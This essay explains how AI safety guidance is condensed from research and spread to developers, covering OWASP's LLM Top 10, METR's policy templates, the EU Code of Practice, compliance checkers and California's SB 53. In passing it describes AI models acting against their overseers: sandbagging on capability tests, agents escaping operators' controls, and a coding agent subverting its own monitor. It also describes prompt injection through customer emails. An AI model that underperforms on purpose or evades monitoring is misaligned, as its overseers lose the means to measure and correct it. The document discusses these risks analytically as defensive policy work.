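# How AI developers learn safety practice from distilled guidance, and whether checklists replace understanding

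## What distilled safety guidance is and who writes it

Distilled safety guidance consists of practical instructions, condensed from research or experience, for people who will not read the originals. In AI development it includes ranked lists of risks, sets of recommended practices, model policies with blanks to fill in, and short briefs on a single subject. Industry bodies, non-profits, governments and volunteer communities write it. Companies use it to decide what to test, what to restrict and what to publish about their systems. (The name has nothing to do with model distillation, the training of one AI model on another's output.)

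Suppose four engineers are about to release an assistant that reads customers' emails to an online shop and can issue refunds. They built it on a large language model (LLM) that another company trained. Nobody on the team has read any research on attacks against such systems, but they have a one-page summary of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that updated the list in August 2026. The list ranks prompt injection first. In prompt injection, text that reaches the model, such as a line in a customer's email, makes it behave in ways the developer did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that some of this text will eventually get through, and to limit the damage by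 giving the model fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions. OWASP also recommends limiting how many requests one source can make.

By Friday, the engineers can remove the tool that edits customer records, cap refunds at a fixed sum and limit how many messages each customer can send in an hour. But they do not learn from the summary why prompt injection comes first. OWASP notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. It says this is because teams defend against it so hard that few clean attacks reach a public database. Security practitioners still rank it first, so the summary gave the engineers an expert judgement they would probably not have reached from the incident record.

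### The main terms

OWASP is an *intermediary*, a body that turns research, law or experience into guidance for developers. OWASP (2025) presents its companion list for AI agents (systems that plan and act with some autonomy) as "distilling" its wider guidance into "a clear starting point".

A *checklist* is a list of items to do, confirm or answer, completed at a set point in the work. The Top 10 is not quite a checklist, because it ranks risks and has no set point for going through them. The four engineers used it as one by going through it item by item before release.

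A *template* is a document with blanks that a developer fills in to produce its own policy or report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote one called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for companies that train their own models but are still well behind the leaders. The company enters a maximum score for each of several public benchmarks, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and ProtocolQA (biology laboratory procedures). Inexpensive tests are enough as long as its models score below every maximum and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If either condition fails, the company must test intensively for hazardous capabilities, protect the model against theft, and halt development if the safeguards are not ready. METR provides scores for comparison, which on ProtocolQA are 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model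 from 2024, but the company still has to choose its own maximums. It also has to name the committee that approves changes and the outside auditor.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and a *frontier safety framework* is its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version, from September 2023, is listed in METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents. The frameworks share many elements, including plans for oversight and for revising the policy, but they also differ substantially. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Nvidia and Cohere put more emphasis on domain-specific risks. Each framework is written as one company's rules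 for itself, but a body like METR can use the frameworks to produce distilled guidance by extracting the common parts for others to copy.

### Reminding, instructing and proving

Guidance can remind skilled people of what they already know, teach it to those who do not, or prove to outsiders that the work was done.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents under training or evaluation act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that one recommended step is to confirm containment before the agents resume work. This step is an example of a reminder, since engineers who train such agents already know what containment is. It is useful because it makes them check when an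 expensive run is idle and everyone wants to restart it.

Newcomers need more detailed guidance because they cannot fill in what it leaves out. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote its June 2026 Engineering Playbook for readers who may include a single researcher running a first evaluation. Without being told, that researcher may not know that a model can fail a test because of poor prompting rather than lack of ability.

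Some guidance helps developers demonstrate safety to people outside their team. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, comes with a template of questions for developers about their safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes them, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute hopes this will standardise both how developers test their safeguards and how they present the results to third parties.

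One document can serve more than one of these purposes. The NIST practices are voluntary, but Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, writes in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that she expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If she is right, a company will have a reason to complete the list even if its engineers don't find it useful.

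The difference also affects which evidence applies. Surgeons and pilots, who use the best-studied checklists, have years of training. Good results in operating theatres are therefore evidence that checklists work as reminders for experts, but much weaker evidence that they help engineers who are new to the subject.

### The bodies that write it

The Frontier Model Forum is the frontier developers' industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page lists issue briefs and longer technical reports, including "Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents" from June 2026.

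The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI condenses law rather than research, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. METR, the main example of a non-profit evaluator that writes guidance, has condensed the Code's safety and security chapter into a sample company policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The sample covers four risks that the company must always analyse: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A company that adapts it is working from a summary of a summary of the statute. METR cautions that the sample safeguards may not be sufficient for the risks listed beside them.

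Partnership on AI (PAI) brings companies together with civil society and academic organisations. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is an interactive tool. A company selects its model type and release plan, and receives a tailored set of practices, divided into a suggested minimum and recommendations that go further. The tool's examples still include Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in early 2024.

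Among government bodies, NIST has an AI centre whose mandate includes developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes advice on testing them. It also belongs to a network of government institutes that completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, who test other people's models.

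In security communities such as OWASP, members write guidance for one another. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to its new Top 10, which also drew on thousands of real incidents. It reports more than 30,000 members and 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. The membership figure counts LinkedIn followers or members, and a download does not show that anyone changed a product, so these numbers show little beyond the guidance's reach.

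### Who helps to write it and who only receives it

Frontier developers help to write much of the guidance they follow, including NIST's ten incident practices. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on sharing information about incidents and responding to them. Two days later, a NIST workshop included slides with nearly the same title, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). NIST then planned a task group for organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Members of that group commented on the ten practices before they came out in October. This arrangement makes sense because few people outside those organisations have seen such an agent escape its controls. It also gives companies a say in the standard that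 courts and customers may later apply to them.

This closeness existed from the start. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) offered a very small number of organisations a "potential menu" of nine groups of practices, some of which frontier companies were already following. The government did not expect companies working at lower levels of risk to consider such a wide range.

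The four engineers are *downstream developers*, people or companies that build products on models trained by others. They receive guidance already written. Guidance for model providers tends to leave advising them to others. Partnership on AI stresses that downstream developers play a crucial role in anticipating the risks of a particular use. But for narrow models released openly, it recommends giving them details of a model's limitations and of safe development practices only as a step beyond the minimum.

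Downstream developers have some opportunity to shape guidance. OWASP's community is open, and NIST received more than 600 responses to a paper on how to identify and authorise AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that those responses shaped the ten design principles that followed, which are for organisations deploying agents. But a team close to a release is unlikely to answer a consultation, so a trade association may have to respond on its behalf. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments to NIST on agent security, includes a warning from an association of app developers that guidance would exclude small developers if it assumed everyone had the capacity of the largest technology companies. Some intermediaries have begun to write guidance for people with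 fewer resources. France's AI evaluation institute, for instance, advises evaluators who are short of time and computing power to identify first which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests.

### Two views of the checklist

People who favour checklists point out that expertise is scarce and that even experts forget. Once somebody who understands prompt injection has worked out that an assistant should hold few permissions, the precaution protects anyone who takes it. A cap on refunds limits the loss even from an attack the engineers have never heard of. If every team had to master the research first, many would release products with neither the understanding nor the cap. A short list is also easier to finish. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, counts more than 200 suggested actions in twelve categories of risk in NIST's 2024 guidance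 on generative AI. Four engineers will not get through that in a week, and they may well do more for their customers by taking ten precautions than by skipping all two hundred. Shankar Krishnan of PromptArmor, a company that supports OWASP's project, adds that agents change faster than anyone can follow alone. Krishnan is not a neutral source, but the observation is difficult to dispute.

Opponents hold that checklists produce compliance without understanding. Many items in AI guidance require judgement, unlike simple actions such as lowering the landing gear. To "minimise permissions", for example, an engineer must decide which permissions the assistant needs. If the assistant can read past orders, an instruction hidden in an email could make it send one customer's address to another. An engineer who does not understand this attack can think that access is harmless, tick the item in good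 faith, and leave the system vulnerable. Worse, the team may stop looking for problems because the list is complete.

Some intermediaries share part of this worry. The UK government warned in 2023 that the science of testing AI was too immature for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also consider unexpected observations and expert forecasts. METR says its sample policies "do not represent recommendations". A company can still copy them, and an outsider would struggle to tell the copied policy from one the company had thought through.

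A specialist quoted in ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) called a NIST draft on AI security great guidance for people without much expertise, but said it needed to explain better when an item applies. Supporters of checklists can take that as a request for a better draft. Opponents doubt that any draft could be good enough, because the people who most need the explanation are the least able to notice a case its writers did not foresee. The four engineers could face such a case within a month, when they connect the assistant to the warehouse system and find nothing on their page about warehouses.

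## How research is condensed into guidance, and what is lost

The engineers' page doesn't mention warehouses because it had to fit on one page. Before that, OWASP's members had limited their list to ten risks. Writers of guidance usually collect existing material, choose practices from it, merge the ones that overlap, word the rest as instructions, ask outsiders to comment, and publish. These steps make the guidance easier to use, but they also make readers less likely to learn when a practice works, why it works, or how sure anyone was about it.

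### Merging 7,741 recommendations into 258

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, condensed 52 guidance documents into a single set of recommendations because many organisations lack the resources to read and reconcile them. The documents came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations, think tanks and universities. They contained 7,741 recommendations, which *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reduces to 258.

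The researchers used quantitative and qualitative methods to condense the documents. They grouped similar recommendations, distilled them into a shorter set under 34 topics such as supply chain, access control and incident response, and then checked the resulting framework. Each of the 258 recommendations has an "AI score", which shows how much of its content comes from guidance specific to AI rather than older advice on cybersecurity, privacy and risk management.

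Much of what disappeared was repetition. According to the report's summary, which a Chinese research site reposted as CSET's *协调人工智能指导*, an organisation would otherwise need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven frameworks to get the same coverage. For a single organisation, the reduction is therefore between three and four to one, which is smaller than thirty to one but still useful.

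*Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a follow-up by Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), turned the 258 recommendations into steps that an organisation can carry out. Their worked example is recommendation IT.1, that an organisation should articulate its mission, develop a strategy to achieve its objectives, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals. They split this into four pairs of an action and a subject: "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems". Splitting all 258 recommendations this way produced 814 pairs. They then used their judgement to group similar pairs, which reduced the total to 232, and each of these became one step in the guide.

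"Align systems" has lost the words "with organizational goals", so anyone who saw only the shortened phrase would have to ask what to align the systems with. They could look it up, because the guide links every step to the recommendation it came from, and through that to the original 52 documents. The links are meant to explain why each step is recommended, but they lead to another recommendation. The guide also cites more than 1,200 resources, but Crichton and colleagues say these are there to show how to carry out a step, not as evidence for recommending it. A company can therefore learn how to do something, and who first advised it, without learning whether anyone has shown that it works.

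Merging does the most damage where two documents give the same advice for different reasons. OWASP recommends narrow permissions because an outsider may slip instructions into the text a model reads. METR's sample company policy recommends limited permissions for AI agents because the model itself might sabotage the company that built it. A merged list can cover both with one line, such as "give agents the fewest permissions they need". A team worried about instructions hidden in customers' emails will read that line and check which tools an attacker could reach through the model. It may not think to stop a coding agent from editing the software that monitors the agent, although METR lists subverted monitoring among the outcomes a company must prevent.

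Some writers try to limit this kind of loss. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for AI in transport systems, merges 154 items from the EU AI Act and two voluntary standards into 12 controls. It lists duties that don't fit as separate entries instead of folding them into a general control. The result is messier, since readers have to handle both the controls and the exceptions. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), by contrast, discarded every guideline that made sense only under its original heading. It used cards to sort the remaining 194 statements, from three companies, first into 12 categories and then into four. Discarding those guidelines is a reasonable way to get a clean set of cards, but it selects for advice that doesn't depend on context.

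### Grounds for choosing a practice

People who compile guidance also have to decide which practices to include. They can rely on measured effect, expert agreement or common use, but these criteria sometimes conflict. In its ranking, for instance, OWASP gave practitioners' judgement of prompt injection more weight than the incident record.

A measured effect is the best reason to recommend a practice, but AI safety practices seldom have one. Many of the harms they are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count how many a given practice prevented. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reviewed earlier proposals, including those from the UK government and Partnership on AI, and found that they lacked any systematic assessment of whether the measures work.

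Common use is much easier to establish. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* invites practitioners to prioritise the practices that were most salient across the existing documents. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and makes common use part of a definition. Its glossary, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines a "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this part of the Code. So a practice could qualify because a dozen companies agree on it, and those same companies would then have to follow it. In many places, however, the Code requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

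If many companies follow a practice, it is at least feasible, but it may not help. The number of documents that recommend it is weak evidence that it does, because guidance writers borrow from one another. Uuk and colleagues list the sources for each measure in their survey, and they cite the UK government's 2023 guidance for at least ten measures. Frontier companies were already following some of the practices in that guidance when the government published it. A company's habit can therefore enter government guidance, then several papers that cite the guidance, and finally a merged framework that presents it as widely supported.

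Expert agreement usually substitutes for measurement, as in the same survey. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures that a provider of general-purpose AI might take. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination and bias. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

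Of the 27 measures, the experts most often agreed that three would be effective: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70% to 91% of experts, depending on the risk), risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86%), and third-party audits before deployment (62% to 87%). At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

Results like these are useful for deciding what to try first. If specialists in bioweapons and specialists in elections both expect incident reporting to help, a guidance writer with no better evidence should not ignore them. Agreement on filtering a model's inputs and outputs ranged from 51% to 84%, so its perceived value depends heavily on the risk. A list that simply includes "input and output filtering" leaves out this variation.

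The percentages do not measure how much a practice improves safety. All 76 experts could agree that a measure is effective while each has only a small effect in mind. The experts also judged a list that others had already filtered, so their broad agreement that the measures are good ideas is partly a result of that selection. The researchers drew up the list from the literature using their own "expertise and subjective judgement", guided by eight criteria, including a plausible link to lower risk, past recommendation by experts, evidence of effectiveness in related fields, and use by some companies but not yet all. They refined an earlier list of 37 measures with the help of a workshop, whose 15 attendees had rated the measures beforehand.

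Only six of the survey's experts (7.9%) came from industry, which makes the very high feasibility ratings less impressive than they look. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well, and that competent regulators would oversee them. A company that adopts a voluntary checklist may meet none of these conditions. The paper lists the assumption among its limitations, but a summary such as "experts rate third-party audits as highly effective" leaves it out.

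A measure can also rank quite differently by agreement than by common use. The researchers list only one source for bringing in outside firms to assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, so someone counting mentions would probably have passed over this measure. It was still among their eight priority measures, with 63% to 83% agreement.

### Wording, review and release

The next step is to write instructions that a stranger can follow. One of the survey's criteria was that a measure should be neither too general nor too specific, and most guidance writers face the same difficulty. Examples help. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) derived responsible-AI guidelines from regulations and standards. Interviews about a draft led the researchers to map duplicate techniques to the same underlying action and to give every guideline an example. An example restores a little of the context lost in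 merging, though a hurried reader may treat it as the whole instruction.

Reviewers catch different errors depending on when they are involved. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers recommendations on creating and using AI evaluations, two reviewers classified each item independently before anyone grouped the items. The authors then asked evaluation researchers for feedback and revised the framework a final time. Independent classification guards against one person's misreading of a source. Outside feedback catches a bad draft, but because outsiders comment on the draft they are given, they are less likely to notice a condition that someone dropped three stages earlier.

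The Code of Practice had a longer review than most guidance gets. Its chairs worked on it for nine months, through several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. They write that it required difficult trade-offs under legal constraints. The public can read the outcome of those trade-offs but mostly has to guess at the arguments behind them. The wording can also change for readers of other languages, because the Code is official only in English and the translations the Future of Life Institute offers are AI-generated.

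The pressure to shorten guidance continues after publication. CSET's 258 recommendations are already condensed, yet CSET's *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises* acknowledges that such a comprehensive approach is probably still a burden for smaller firms, and proposes some achievable first steps for them. Those firms will be reading a selection from a guide to a framework distilled from 52 documents, which may well be the right thing to give them.

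### One instruction, from METR to the EU and back

The instruction to bring out everything a model can do when testing it for dangerous capabilities shows what changes when research is condensed into guidance. This is called *elicitation*. Suppose a model solves two out of ten hacking challenges. It may be bad at hacking, but it may also have refused some of the tasks, lacked a tool that a real attacker would give it, or run out of time. It might also have recognised the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The reason matters because a company may use a low score to justify weaker safeguards.

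METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model has dangerous autonomous capabilities, along with guidelines on elicitation. It limited the protocol to risks from autonomous systems and warned that it would not catch other kinds, though it thought the elicitation guidelines might help with any test of capabilities. METR announced the collection as a "beta" and an early working draft, numbered it version 0.1, and called the protocol its current best guess. The protocol tries to avoid being overly conservative. The *Autonomy Evals Guide* lists among the strengths of the elicitation guidelines that they make a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost, so METR presented the amount of effort it asked for as a compromise.

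The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques. These must minimise the risk that testers underestimate the model and the risk that it deceives them. The Code suggests fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the computing power available during the test, the rate limits, the tools and the *scaffolding* (the software around a model that lets it act in several steps). Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the conditions in which customers will use it.

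The Code keeps the main reason for elicitation and adds a useful standard of comparison, since "as well as a relevant attacker could" is more definite than "thoroughly". It omits METR's tentativeness, which is partly excusable because a text that sounds binding can hardly require companies to follow somebody's best guess. This instruction also omits the trade-off between safety and cost, although elsewhere the Code makes effort proportionate to risk. The term "state of the art" raises another difficulty. The Code defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, so a company has to know the research that the instruction condenses in order to tell whether it is complying.

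**METR's sample policy.** METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, last updated in August 2025, is written in the voice of an imaginary developer, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. Several things shift between the two:

| | The Code | METR's sample policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Elicit the model's capabilities and minimise the risk of underestimating them | Elicit "the upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities |
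| Purpose of extra computing power, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and prompting | Avoiding both underestimation and deception | Identifying and preventing deception |
| Length of a test run | Budget for "sufficiently long" runs | Continue until performance starts to plateau, or until the run costs as much as a skilled human would |
| Time for the testing team | Enough to do the work competently; at least 20 business days suits most cases | Enough to do the work rigorously, in proportion to the risk and the method |

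The second row shows a small edit that changes the meaning. In the Code, better tools and more computing power are ways of getting an accurate result from any model. In the sample policy, the same list is tied only to deception, so a developer who is sure that its model doesn't deceive anyone could regard the whole list as optional. METR largely fixes this a few lines later, where it tells developers to fine-tune the model and experiment with scaffolds and tools to raise its performance.

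The loss of the 20 business days is plainer, because they were the only figure in this part of the Code that a manager could compare with a release schedule. The sample policy does contain a different figure. It says the testing team should find out whether anyone spent at least one full-time week eliciting the model's abilities on complex tasks. But this is only information to pass on, and a company could truthfully answer that no one did.

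METR also restored a good deal of practical detail. In its sample policy, it tells testers to use "helpful-only" versions of the model, which have not been trained to refuse requests, especially where refusals would spoil the result. The Code mentions such versions only in its rules on testers' access. METR adds that testers should read through what the model did to check for tasks that are broken or wrongly scored. These details make METR's page more useful to an engineer than the Code's.

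The sample policy keeps the rule for when to stop but leaves out the reason for it. The reason is presumably that a criminal would hire a skilled person once the model costs more. If so, the rule is sensible for ordinary hacking but doubtful for tasks that hardly any skilled person would agree to do, such as making a biological weapon. An engineer who knew the reason would see this exception.

Finally, METR puts many of its own doubts in bracketed notes to the company that will adapt the document, and a company that completes the template will naturally delete these notes. In one of them, METR cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm. The policy also cites METR's 2024 guidelines by title in a footnote, without mentioning that METR released them as a beta. The summary at the front reduces the entire subject to one line about requiring state-of-the-art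 techniques "to avoid underestimating model capabilities". A line like this may be all that outsiders ever read, because the Code requires a company to publish only a summarised version of its policy, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

In this one example, condensing research into guidance preserves practical steps well and can even improve them. The guidance keeps reasons when they are short enough to fit inside the instruction, but it conveys poorly how certain the findings are.

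### Tools that condense the EU AI Act

Software now does some of this condensing for individual companies. A developer describes an AI system to a compliance checker, or answers questions about it, and receives a report on which parts of the EU's AI Act apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic study of these tools, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They searched the web as a developer might, found 45 checkers, and chose 12 that were public and popular, were based on the final law, and actually assessed something. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

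Eight of the tools are questionnaires, and in six of these the next question depends on the last answer. Two are chat assistants. The remaining two analyse a model's documentation or its benchmark results. The researchers wrote six scenarios to cover the main branches of the law:

- emotion recognition in a workplace, which the Act prohibits
- software that screens job applicants, which is high-risk
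- a customer-service chatbot for an online shop, which has duties of transparency
- a company that offers a general-purpose model to others
- an email spam filter, which poses minimal risk
- a model used only for research, which is outside the Act's scope

They ran all six through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The other four tools don't produce comparable reports, so the findings about wording concern eight tools, while those about legal coverage concern all 12.

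One tool's reports averaged 46 words, while another's averaged 1,023. All eight tools stated a level of risk and some obligations, but only four established the user's role, such as whether the company had built the system or was only using it. The Act assigns different duties to each role, so a report that doesn't establish the role can give a company the wrong obligations.

The researchers measured how definite the reports were by counting hedges. They used 213 cues from an earlier research project on uncertain language, including auxiliary verbs and adverbs that weaken a claim. The average share of sentences containing at least one cue was 0.650, or roughly two in three. Collections of scientific and similar text score between 0.13 and 0.23 on comparable measures. The researchers give those figures only for scale, since scientific papers and compliance reports have different purposes,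 and they treat their own count as a screening measure. They accept that some hedging is right, because the law can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but they object that the reports rarely distinguish a missing fact from a qualification in the law itself. For instance, one report states that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly" and does not explain how the user could find out.

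A tool with few hedges can still be wrong. The TÜV Risk Navigator had the lowest hedging score of the eight tools, at 0.339, while the European Commission's own checker had one of the highest, at 0.828. When a user selected "real-time biometric identification", the TÜV tool immediately classed the system as prohibited. The actual prohibition is narrower, and another checker's question matched it by specifying remote identification in public places for law enforcement. The TÜV tool left out those conditions, so a private company with a lawful system would have had to give a false answer to continue.

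The other measure, *keyword loss of specificity*, is the share of sentences with a directive word, such as "must", "should" or "need", that don't tell the reader to do something. Of the 220 sentences with such a word, 168 were not ones the researchers had labelled as instructions, a loss of 0.764. Averaging the scores of the individual reports gives 0.840. A loss of 0.669 was considered poor in an earlier study of 15 information-security policies.

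In the chatbot scenario, which is close to the case of the four engineers, one tool produced the sentence "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2". The engineers would learn that they have a duty but would still have to work out what to change in their product. Another tool did better with the workplace scenario, advising the company to move to a different area of application or limit the system's use.

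This measure depends heavily on what counts as actionable. If statements of duties count, the loss falls from 0.764 to 0.150, because about 135 of the 168 sentences stated an obligation without explaining how to meet it. Tao and colleagues point out that this may be all a tool is meant to do. Several are presented as ways to classify a system's risk, and a tool that names the right duties has arguably done that job. It is therefore fair to say that most of the directive sentences gave no procedure, but not that most were useless.

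The gaps in legal coverage are harder to excuse as a matter of definition. Ten of the 12 tools covered Articles 5 and 6, which determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 set out what the provider of a high-risk system must do: manage risks, govern data, document the system, keep records, inform those who deploy it, provide for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Only four or five tools covered each of these articles, and none of the six branching questionnaires covered any of them.

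Tao and colleagues attribute this to the form of the tools. Questionnaires suit classification because a developer can answer yes or no to questions such as whether a system screens job applicants. The Commission has also published guidance on classification that tool-makers can copy from. Judging whether a company's training data are well governed or its logs adequate takes evidence from inside the company, which a few such questions can't provide. The two tools that analyse documents and test results cover most of Articles 9 to 15, but they are also the two that leave out Articles 5 and 6. The chat assistants cover all of Articles 9 to 15, partly because a chatbot can discuss any article on request. One assistant classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

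The figures measure coverage, not accuracy, because the researchers did not try to determine the correct legal answer for every output, which depends on detailed facts. Two annotators did the coding and resolved their disagreements by discussion, without calculating their initial rate of agreement. The researchers warn that the tools may create a false sense of compliance, which seems likely because none of the 12 checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Since the study examined reports and included no users, it cannot show how many developers stop at the risk label and never get to Articles 9 to 15.

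As a remedy, they propose that a report state its current conclusion, name any missing fact, and explain how the conclusion would change once the user supplied it. This approach would suit other guidance too. The four engineers might then read that transparency duties apply to their assistant while it only serves customers, and that it would become high-risk if the shop began using it to screen job applicants.

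## How guidance spreads among AI developers, and how much of it they adopt

Guidance reaches AI companies through working groups, templates, public promises, rankings, customers, laws and people who change jobs. Some of these channels make a recommended practice easier to adopt, and others put pressure on companies that ignore it. Together they have been fairly good at getting companies to publish documents, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how anyone builds AI.

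### The channels and their incentives

People take guidance with them when they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors, lists several of these moves in its notes. One co-author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under that law. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. A company that hires someone like this learns the reasons for a recommendation as well as its wording, and has someone to ask when the recommendation doesn't fit a case.

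Working groups spread practices between companies even when staff don't move between them. Each member also learns what its rivals do, which makes a burdensome precaution look like less of a disadvantage. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would set practical benchmarks for safety commitments the three have already made in public, so the companies would help decide what counts as keeping their own promises. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination, so the body may mostly spread practices among companies that already agree.

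Templates make a safety policy easier to write but hardly any easier to follow, since a company still has to run the tests and perhaps delay a release. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such policies, links to METR's own samples and offers help to companies that want to write one.

Public promises are easy to make, and they put a company's reputation at risk only if somebody checks whether the company keeps them. The newest are the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported in December 2026 that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

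Organisations that rank companies do some of the checking. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, published one such ranking in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They concede that a ranking can also reward strong promises that a company makes mainly for its reputation.

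Customers can refuse to buy, and a small firm is likely to feel lost sales sooner than the effects of a bad ranking. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one developer, who said banking customers put privacy first, masked customers' personal details before feeding the data into a model. But customers mostly press for protection against harm to themselves. A bank has much more reason to ask about leaked account details than about whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

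Law adds penalties, and over about two years it turned one non-profit's suggestion into a duty.

### From METR's proposal to California's law

In 2023, METR proposed that AI companies decide in advance which model abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would call for stronger protection, and hold back if that protection wasn't ready. This is the idea behind frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

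METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. About a year and a half after the Seoul summit, 60% of the signatories had kept their most visible promise, which was to publish a framework.

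All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development and only seven cover elicitation. Both can delay a product, which may be why fewer companies included them.

By then, legislators had taken up the frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. In July 2025, California State Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that expanded his Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the new provisions to an expert working group the governor had convened. California enacted the bill that September.

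The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and report serious incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois was the first to require independent audits, which must take place every year.

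These laws let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors explain that SB 53 lets developers design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify what they say. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable, but the design also gives companies a reason to promise less, because SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the company can be fined for breaking it.

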